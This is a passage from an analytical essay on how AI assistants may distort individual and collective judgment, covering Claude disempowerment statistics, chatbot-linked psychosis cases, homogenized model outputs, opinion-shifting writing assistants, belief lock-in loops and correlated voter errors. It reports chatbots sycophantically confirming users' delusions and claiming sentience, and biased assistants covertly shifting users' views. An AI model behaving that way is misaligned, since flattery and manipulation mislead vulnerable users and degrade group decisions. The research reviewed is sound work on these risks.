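*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, analyzes 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a conversation "disempowering" to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less faithful to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next, they mostly measured the potential for these harms.

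The researchers distinguished three types of distortion. An assistant could distort a user's beliefs about reality. It could distort value judgments, if the user lets it decide who is right or whether a partner is a bad person. It could also distort actions, for example if the user sends an ex-partner a message that the assistant wrote entirely. Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each type. For beliefs about reality, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information as severe. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives the approximate rates.

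| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures are shares of conversations, and one troubled person may account for many conversations. A case can also be rated severe even if the user isn't delusional. One of Anthropic's examples is an assistant that confirms, without caveats, a user's guess that they have a rare disease. Even so, Sharma and colleagues estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

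The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and none of distorted value judgments. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who later regret following an assistant's advice seldom come back to say so. But the figures could be too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those errors would account for about 40% of the cases of distorted belief. The researchers found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

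The conversations that could distort beliefs resembled the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model. Users asked for confirmation, got it in words like "CONFIRMED" and "100%", and built on it, so most of these conversations escalated. In one group, users treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and the assistant agreed. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. The assistant rarely made things up outright, so one that never did would still have much of this problem.

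About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot fully explain the increase. More sycophantic models are probably not the main reason either, since Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. The researchers could not tell whether people had become more willing to confide in the assistant or whether, as models improved, fewer people bothered to report simple failures, leaving conversations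 with this potential as a larger share of the sample.

For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up from users than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they regretted it, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This supports the claim in premise 4 that people cannot easily notice damage to their own judgment. It also gives developers who train on such ratings a reason to worry, though one of Anthropic's standard reward models did not favor or discourage disempowering answers much.

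In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, according to *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week. Any service of that size has many users with psychotic illnesses, whatever its effect on them, so the estimate doesn't show how many of these people were in trouble because of ChatGPT.

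Hospital records give much smaller numbers. Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use had apparently made worse. They write that this agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but a share of patients over more than three years can't be meaningfully compared with a share of weekly users or of messages. The figure is probably also an undercount, because the search could find a case only if a clinician had asked about chatbots or the patient had mentioned one, and someone had written it down.

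### Whether assistants cause the delusions

Assistants might cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or they might speed up or worsen delusions that were already forming. Or they might attract people who are becoming ill and would have become just as ill without them. If only the last of these happens, the cases are no evidence for premise 1.

Some delusions about chatbots would be expected even if chatbots did not cause psychosis. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) points out that people with psychosis have built the latest technology into their delusions for more than a century. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous observes that people often have delusions about television without anyone concluding that television makes them psychotic. He describes someone developing schizophrenia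 who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came.

Torous thinks chatbots are trickier than television because they really talk back. He and two colleagues distinguish four roles a chatbot can play. A catalyst triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier worsens existing symptoms, a co-author develops a harmful story with the user, and an object is what the delusion is about. Torous believes that catalyst cases are very rare.

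The Vanderbilt records fit this view. Bergson and colleagues classified the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of their 28 cases (64%), an object in six and a catalyst in three. One case fitted none of these roles. In the six object cases, the chatbot may have contributed no more to the delusion than a television would have.

Their main finding was that 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The share was lower in two comparison groups from the same records. It was 18% among patients with psychotic disorders who used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and 29% among those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Most of the 28 had already had some psychiatric care, so the high share of first episodes may not mean that chatbots were making healthy people ill. The records show a history of psychiatric medication for 25 of them and outpatient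 treatment for 24.

One of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, offered another explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). People in the early stages of psychosis have strange experiences and are "hungry for answers", so they ask a chatbot. On this account, the illness leads them to the chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model whose later update became notorious for flattery. This timing is only weak evidence that the model contributed. Many more people were using ChatGPT by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem, so most cases would probably be recent anyway.

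Several causes can be at work in a single case. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe, while using a chatbot, that she was in contact with her dead brother. Hers is one of the best candidates for a case in which the chatbot was a catalyst. But she had also been going without sleep, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Torous notes that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. A chatbot could therefore contribute to psychosis just by keeping people awake, whatever it told them.

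In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whom they treated after he took drugs and became manic. The chatbot did not start his illness, but it seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Most psychiatrists who propose a mechanism attribute these delusions to both the person's vulnerability and the assistant's behavior. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that existing vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with sycophancy and invented information. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* compares chatbots to other triggers in vulnerable people, such as a strong drug or a breakup, though he had not yet treated such a case. If this is right, it is hard to distinguish creating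 a delusion from speeding one up. A breakup that triggers psychosis in a predisposed person at 20 may have caused it or brought forward an episode that would have happened at 25.

Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Nine of the logs involve supposed scientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot implied that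 it was sentient. These are correlations, and people who are more absorbed to begin with may both prompt such messages and stay longer.

The researchers classified more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but they counted summarizing what the user had just said to show understanding, which many good listeners do. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users and left out logs without evidence of delusions. The study therefore cannot show how often chatbots encourage delusions, or whether these people would have been well without the chatbots. Moore cautiously concluded that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals, as quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

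Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that different models respond differently to the same user, so assistants do more than reflect what users bring to them. They had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded every reply. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5, including flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn. The two models suggested seeking help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a real user would probably need it most.

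They also compared the website with the direct connection that software developers use, through which researchers usually run their tests. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the direct connection as on the website. Through the direct connection, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior in August 2025. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the reinforcement of delusions within weeks, and published tests may not describe what users get. However, the simulated user may not behave like a real one, and 20 turns is short compared with the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs.

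In other tests, too, the newer model was better but not good. In an experiment in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, all three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to messages that a psychotic person might write. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use.

The evidence above makes it likely that assistants worsen some delusions that were already forming, which would be enough for premise 1 in those cases. The evidence that assistants make previously healthy people psychotic is much thinner and consists of a few cases with other possible causes. A rise in first psychotic episodes as chatbots spread would be stronger evidence, but none of these studies measured whether one has occurred. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study comparing patients' chat logs with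 their treatment records, which might show whether the delusion or the chatbot's support for it came first.

### From a small minority to collective judgment

Even on the highest of these estimates, people with delusions are a tiny share of the population, too few to swing a large election. Their delusions also do not shift their views in the same direction. One man believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel and another that his relatives are spying on him, and neither belief implies anything about how to regulate AI. Severe harm to a few people is a serious matter for medicine and for the companies involved, but by itself it does little to support premise 2, that the shifts add up across people.

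Delusions could matter more if the people affected held important posts. If 10,000 people worldwide have jobs in which their judgment about AI matters a great deal, and they show signs of psychosis or mania as often as OpenAI's users do, seven of them would show such signs in any given week. Their colleagues would probably notice a delusion, and most institutions do not let one person decide alone. Colleagues would be less likely to notice that a regulator or chief executive had merely become too sure of a bad plan after discussing it with an assistant every evening.

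Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to the "yes-men" who surround powerful people, and suggest that their model could help explain why such people sometimes seem detached from reality. The comparison also suggests that a sycophantic chatbot would do little further harm to a president whose staff already agree with everything. It would do more harm to a mid-level official or a safety researcher who used to test ideas on frank colleagues and now tests them on an assistant first.

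The other route is through milder effects on far more people. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about one conversation in 60 had mild potential to distort beliefs. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have one of these about every six weeks, if they were spread evenly. Most would be trivial, like the uncorrected statistic, and a friend or a search engine might have done no better. But the potential for distortion extends beyond private life. About 5% of conversations about society and culture had moderate or severe potential for some type of distortion, second only to conversations about relationships and roughly level with those about health.

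Small errors of this kind may still largely cancel out across people, because sycophancy reinforces whatever each person already thinks. To shift the average opinion, assistants would have to push many people in the same direction, regardless of what they believed before.

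## Homogenized opinion: many people, few models

A handful of models answer most of the questions people ask AI assistants. If those models tend to give everyone the same answers, they could shift the average opinion, which flattery alone would not do. Researchers use the word "homogenization" for three different losses of variety: in what models write, in what people write with a model's help, and in what people believe.

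Suppose a thousand students ask an assistant for an essay on school uniforms and all get roughly the same one. Some will rewrite it, so the essays their teachers read may vary more than the assistant's did. A student can also hand in an essay against uniforms unchanged and still like uniforms. Similar answers from an assistant are therefore not evidence that people write similar things, and similar writing is not evidence that people hold similar opinions. Premise 2, that the shifts add up across people, mainly concerns people's opinions, though what they write matters too, because other people read it.

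### What models write

A model trained only to predict text can imitate a very wide range of writers. Training on human approval narrows that range, even if raters' preferences are mild. Suppose such a model, asked for a metaphor for time, would choose a river 40% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 30%, and raters prefer the river to each of the others 62% of the time. In the idealized training process that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, at an optimization strength of β = 5, the river's share would rise to almost 90%.

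Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that safety training steers models away from anything raters find controversial. They also say that newer training on problems with checkable answers makes a model's reasoning more consistent but leaves it using fewer of the valid ways to reach an answer.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of the result, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as for a motto or a product description, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Identical texts score 1 on this measure and unrelated ones close to 0.

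In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause. The developers may have used similar data, or trained their models on text that other models wrote.

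They also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Reward models, which score answers during training, matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one answer above others that people like equally, and training would then narrow the output toward that answer even though no majority of raters preferred it.

The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes simply from answering the same question. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but they share no topic or vocabulary, and Jiang and colleagues offer that figure only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time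 as a thief. These answers already scored about 0.7, with between 20% and 32% of pairs above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models, most of them newer, write metaphors for time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. The river has also long been a popular metaphor among human writers, going back at least to Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how often people today would choose it. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but abandoned the data because they suspected that AI had written most of it.

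Users can ask for more variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Few people will bother with such wording, but a developer could include it in the assistant's standing instructions.

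Developers have some reason to build models that give varied answers. A model that always proposes the same hypothesis is of little use for scientific discovery, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues agree that this creates pressure for variety. They expect the pressure to be weak in government communications, legal work, finance and health care, where institutions prefer predictable language that exposes them to little liability.

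Repetition in mottos and metaphors is weak evidence about public opinion, since a model that always compares time to a river could still give varied accounts of rent control. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Motoki and colleagues (2024), who found that models tend to favor certain political positions, and by Buyl and colleagues (2026), who found that models reflect their creators' ideologies. The second finding is some evidence against a single shared slant, since the creators do not all agree.

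### What people write with them

Padmakumar and He (2024) found that people who wrote with a model tuned to follow instructions produced less varied content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but their collective work less diverse. Because each writer benefits, none has a reason to stop using AI.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on political writing. 1,501 British adults wrote a paragraph on each of three proposals, drawn from a pool of 100 on subjects such as immigration and health care. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points, or only a number showing how far they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their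 opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, including how confident and educated the writer seemed, without knowing which paragraphs came from AI.

On 22 of the 29 attributes, the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the ones people had written alone. This happened partly because the AI changed weak writing most. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points out of 100 in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained about three. Text can become more uniform without becoming more moderate, since the writers also came across as more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points on average.

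Standardization has real benefits. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative, and a tenant who writes badly may get a fairer hearing from the council if her letter reads like everyone else's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that consistency helps people understand one another, but worry about it crowding out other ways of describing the problem. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across to readers, not whether the range of arguments shrank. Their results do support the worry that officials will misread the public from its letters, since readers of the AI-assisted paragraphs took the writers to be more confident, richer and better educated.

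All three assistants changed the writing in much the same ways, so switching products would not have helped. The changes were about half as large when the AI worked from a full paragraph the person had written as when it had only a number or bullet points.

Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The AI's version may have better expressed what they already thought, or they may have begun to adopt its version of their opinion. The experiment cannot show which, because nobody measured the writers' opinions again afterward.

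In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, or a similar warning. They edited no more than the other writers and were just as likely to prefer the AI's text. The researchers then used reward models to select drafts closer to the writer's actual position. This reduced the distortion, but writers accepted these drafts less often, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave the distortion in.

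### What people come to believe

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known experiment on belief, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterward.

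When a participant in the study by Jakesch and colleagues argued firmly against the view the model was assigned, the model's suggestions began to shift toward the participant's view. The researchers countered this by inserting a hidden reminder just before the latest sentence. Without the reminder, the assistant would presumably have drifted toward whatever the user thought. Sycophancy may therefore keep people with firm opinions from being drawn toward a common view, but it would also confirm the opinions they already have.

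Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), with 2,582 people in two experiments. In the first, an assistant suggested phrases in favor of standardized testing, and users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions shifted too. That comparison is less reliable, because people who refuse every suggestion may already differ from the rest.

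The second experiment was stronger because the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. It covered the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants who wrote with the AI assistant again moved toward its position, while those who wrote alone did not. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

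Researchers have proposed several explanations for why writing with an assistant would change a person's mind more than reading does. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that writers stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging and developing the ones the assistant suggests. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test mechanisms, but Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall.

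Telling participants that the assistant was biased, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Some other warnings have worked better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people that the model was biased against their own party made them argue back more and cut its effect by 28%, though most of the effect remained. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who classified tissue samples picked up less of the AI's bias when warned that it could make mistakes. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a label saying that AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive.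 A warning may work better when it gives people a motive to resist or when they can check the answer themselves.

These experiments show that a slanted assistant can shift many people's opinions in the same direction. They don't show that ordinary assistants do this, because the researchers added the slant deliberately. None of the experiments measured whether the change lasted for months. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, an ordinary chatbot did not change political attitudes. An ordinary assistant's slant would also be weaker than one that researchers reinforce at every sentence. Still, a weak slant could matter in a close vote. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election.

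Convergence is also not always harmful. The opinions of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants converged because many gave up a view that most economists reject. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is probably the clearest case of an unmodified assistant reducing differences of opinion, and participants' judgment improved. Convergence would support premise 2 only if the models agreed on something false or left out something important, because everyone's errors would then be correlated.

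Mass media raise the same concern. Newspapers and television gave millions of people one account of events, and search engines send most people to the same few pages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on decades of research which found that media rarely convert people but do influence which issues they think about and how they describe them. They expect assistants to have a similar influence, except that conversations with an assistant are private, whereas a newspaper's rivals can publicly point out its slant. This difference seems real but overstated, because anyone can put the same question to the same assistant and publish the answer, as researchers regularly do. Such checks will become harder as assistants remember their users and tailor answers to them.

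### The feedback loop

Models learn from human text, people take up some of what the models write, and later models learn from the text those people publish. Some of this is certainly happening. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. People also defer to machines on small matters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed.

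*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a loop could fix a whole population on a false belief. In its model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown quantity, and each keeps taking noisy measurements of it. In every round, the AI combines the people's current opinions, weighting each person's confidence by λ₁, and reports the result to everyone. Each person then combines the report with their own measurements, giving the report a weight of λ₂. People mistakenly treat the report as independent evidence. Because it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, they count their own evidence twice, and then again in later rounds.

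To see what this does, follow one unit of confidence around the loop. A person passes λ₁ of it to the AI, which passes λ₂ of that to each of the N − 1 people. Altogether they now hold

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this is less than 1, the echo dies away and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo multiplies with every trip while new measurements only add up at a steady rate, so the earliest opinions drown out everything that people learn later. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

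That threshold looks alarmingly low for an assistant with a billion users, but as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the weights probably shrink as the group grows. If the AI averaged people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the threshold would be λ₂ = 1. Beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves, which they might on some subjects.

The theorem also does not imply that the group's error will be large. Above the threshold, the group is certain not to settle on exactly the true value, but it could settle very near it. The early measurements in the model are independent, and the average of a hundred independent measurements is usually close to the truth. The result would be much worse if people started with a shared mistake, because they could no longer correct it. In this version of the model, people also never talk to one another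 or check facts outside the loop.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions on topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that summarized their opinions back to them. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the opinion scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The same model also played every part, whereas real people are less alike and get information from other sources.

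The only evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues dropped 97,809 conversations that looked automated and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users typed. That variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.

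They also checked whether variety began to fall faster when a new version of a model replaced the old one. On their main measure it did at all three switches they could examine, though other measures were less consistent for one of the switches. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and it may be weaker than that. People's messages to a chatbot show what they want help with, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. A new version might also attract different tasks. And a drop in variety after a switch does not show that the new model had learned from text the old one influenced, which is what makes the process a loop. The question may take a long time to settle. In research on recommendation algorithms, the closest precedent,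 reviewers still disagree after many experiments about whether those algorithms trap people in echo chambers.

A better test is feasible. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users, so that researchers could compare what those users come to believe with what the other users come to believe. The companies that run the assistants could conduct the same experiment with far more people for much longer.

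## When individual errors make a group judge worse

Premise 2 is that the shifts assistants cause add up across people, and that the errors assistants correct do not outweigh them. A group can judge well despite many individual errors if its members are wrong about different things, but it does much worse when they are all wrong about the same thing. This can happen even as each member becomes more accurate.

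### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem covers questions with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake gives no clue about anyone else's. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

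Suppose 101 residents vote on whether a planned flood wall would protect their town, and each is independently right 60% of the time. On average, about 61 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 51 vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve. Even with a secret ballot, voters who never speak to each other make the same mistakes if they have all read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes, including shared concepts and even noise or heat in the room. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measures how much people's errors overlap in practice. Three people who label the same photograph are all wrong 39 times as often as three independent people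 of the same accuracy would be. Three forecasters answering the same question are all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters would be.

Shared errors also limit what a group gains by averaging its members' estimates. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

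σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. At ρ = 0.05, the average of a million people's estimates has a variance of about 0.05σ², the same as the average of 20 independent estimates. Adding another million people would barely reduce that variance.

Occasional copying is enough to produce that correlation. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyzes voters who each copy one shared source with probability π and otherwise rely on their own judgment. If the source is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². The correlation therefore reaches 0.05 when each voter copies the source about 22% of the time.

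### When half the voters copy one assistant

If 50 of the 101 residents ask the same assistant about the flood wall and vote as it suggests, the majority is right almost exactly as often as the assistant. When the assistant is right, the majority is right as long as at least one of the other 51 voters is. When the assistant is wrong, all 51 have to be right to outvote the 50 who followed it, and the chance of that is 0.6^51, or about one in 200 billion.

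If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the average voter's accuracy rises from 60% to about 75%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, so the majority makes the wrong decision five times as often. Each copier has gained 30 percentage points of accuracy, so none has an obvious reason to stop. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the average voter's accuracy rises to about 79% and the majority's to 99%. To help the group, the assistant has to be more accurate than the group was without it, which is a much higher standard than being more accurate than its individual users.

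Fewer copiers do less damage. With ten people copying the 90% assistant, the majority is still right about 98% of the time, because the other 91 can usually outvote them. With 20, it is right about 93% of the time. Karge's formula implies that in a very large electorate of such voters, the majority can overrule the assistant's mistakes only if voters copy it less than one time in six.

If an assistant is purely sycophantic and agrees with whatever each resident already thinks, nobody changes sides and the majority is still right 98% of the time. Such an assistant can harm the group only by making people surer of their views and so harder to correct.

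That harm can still be large. Suppose a newspaper misreports the height of past floods, lowering each resident's chance of being right to 40%. The majority is then right only 2% of the time. The newspaper prints a correction, which would restore individual accuracy to 60% and the majority's accuracy to 98%. But if flattery has made half of the residents who would have changed their minds too confident to do so, individual accuracy recovers only to 50%, and the majority is right half the time.

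Flattery could also make it harder to tell who knows what. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites evidence that groups judge better when they give more weight to their more expert members. Residents at a town meeting rarely have a record of who has been right before, so they may go by how confident each speaker sounds, which stops being useful if an assistant has made everybody confident.

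### What the example leaves out

The example compares the assistant with independent voters, but real voters were never independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. At those correlations, a million people judge only about as well as three to ten independent ones. If the 50 people who copy the assistant used to copy a newspaper columnist who was right 80% of the time, switching to an assistant that is right 90% of the time would make the majority more accurate.

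The residents in the example also never talk to each other. Discussion makes people's errors less independent, yet it often improves the group's judgment. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) note that averaging the conclusions of small groups that have discussed a question is more accurate than averaging the same people's separate guesses. They had language models deliberate and found that groups of different models improved, while groups of copies of one model did not. Residents who have all consulted the same assistant may similarly have less to tell each other.

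The most doubtful assumption is that people copy blindly. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer*, tested this at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two experiments, some novices had an AI's help while training, while diagnosing, or both. The AI estimated the chance of cancer and highlighted suspicious features. The researchers then combined the novices' diagnoses by majority vote in committees of three.

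| AI help | One novice | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| In diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| In both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, shared errors lowered the committees' accuracy by about five percentage points. AI help during diagnosis cut that loss to about two points, the opposite of what happens to the 101 voters. The novices who had help only during diagnosis disagreed with the AI's classification 23% of the time when it was right and 67% of the time when it was wrong. AI help only during training raised the loss slightly, perhaps because it taught everyone to look for the same features, but those committees still did better than the ones with no help.

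In the second experiment, one group of novices lost the AI halfway through. They then diagnosed 87.7% of the remaining scans correctly, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had it, so relying on the AI had not weakened their judgment. However, these novices could check what the AI had highlighted against the scan itself. Someone who asks an assistant whether a flood wall will hold usually has much less to check the answer against.

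Residents might also use different assistants, but this helps little if the assistants make the same mistakes. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who shared no sources but answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would both be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time.

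Spiro also checked whether the models' errors had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no significant influence remained after Spiro allowed for people's general movement toward the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the later forecasts date from only about two months after the launch and the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

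### Whether opinions can diverge and converge at once

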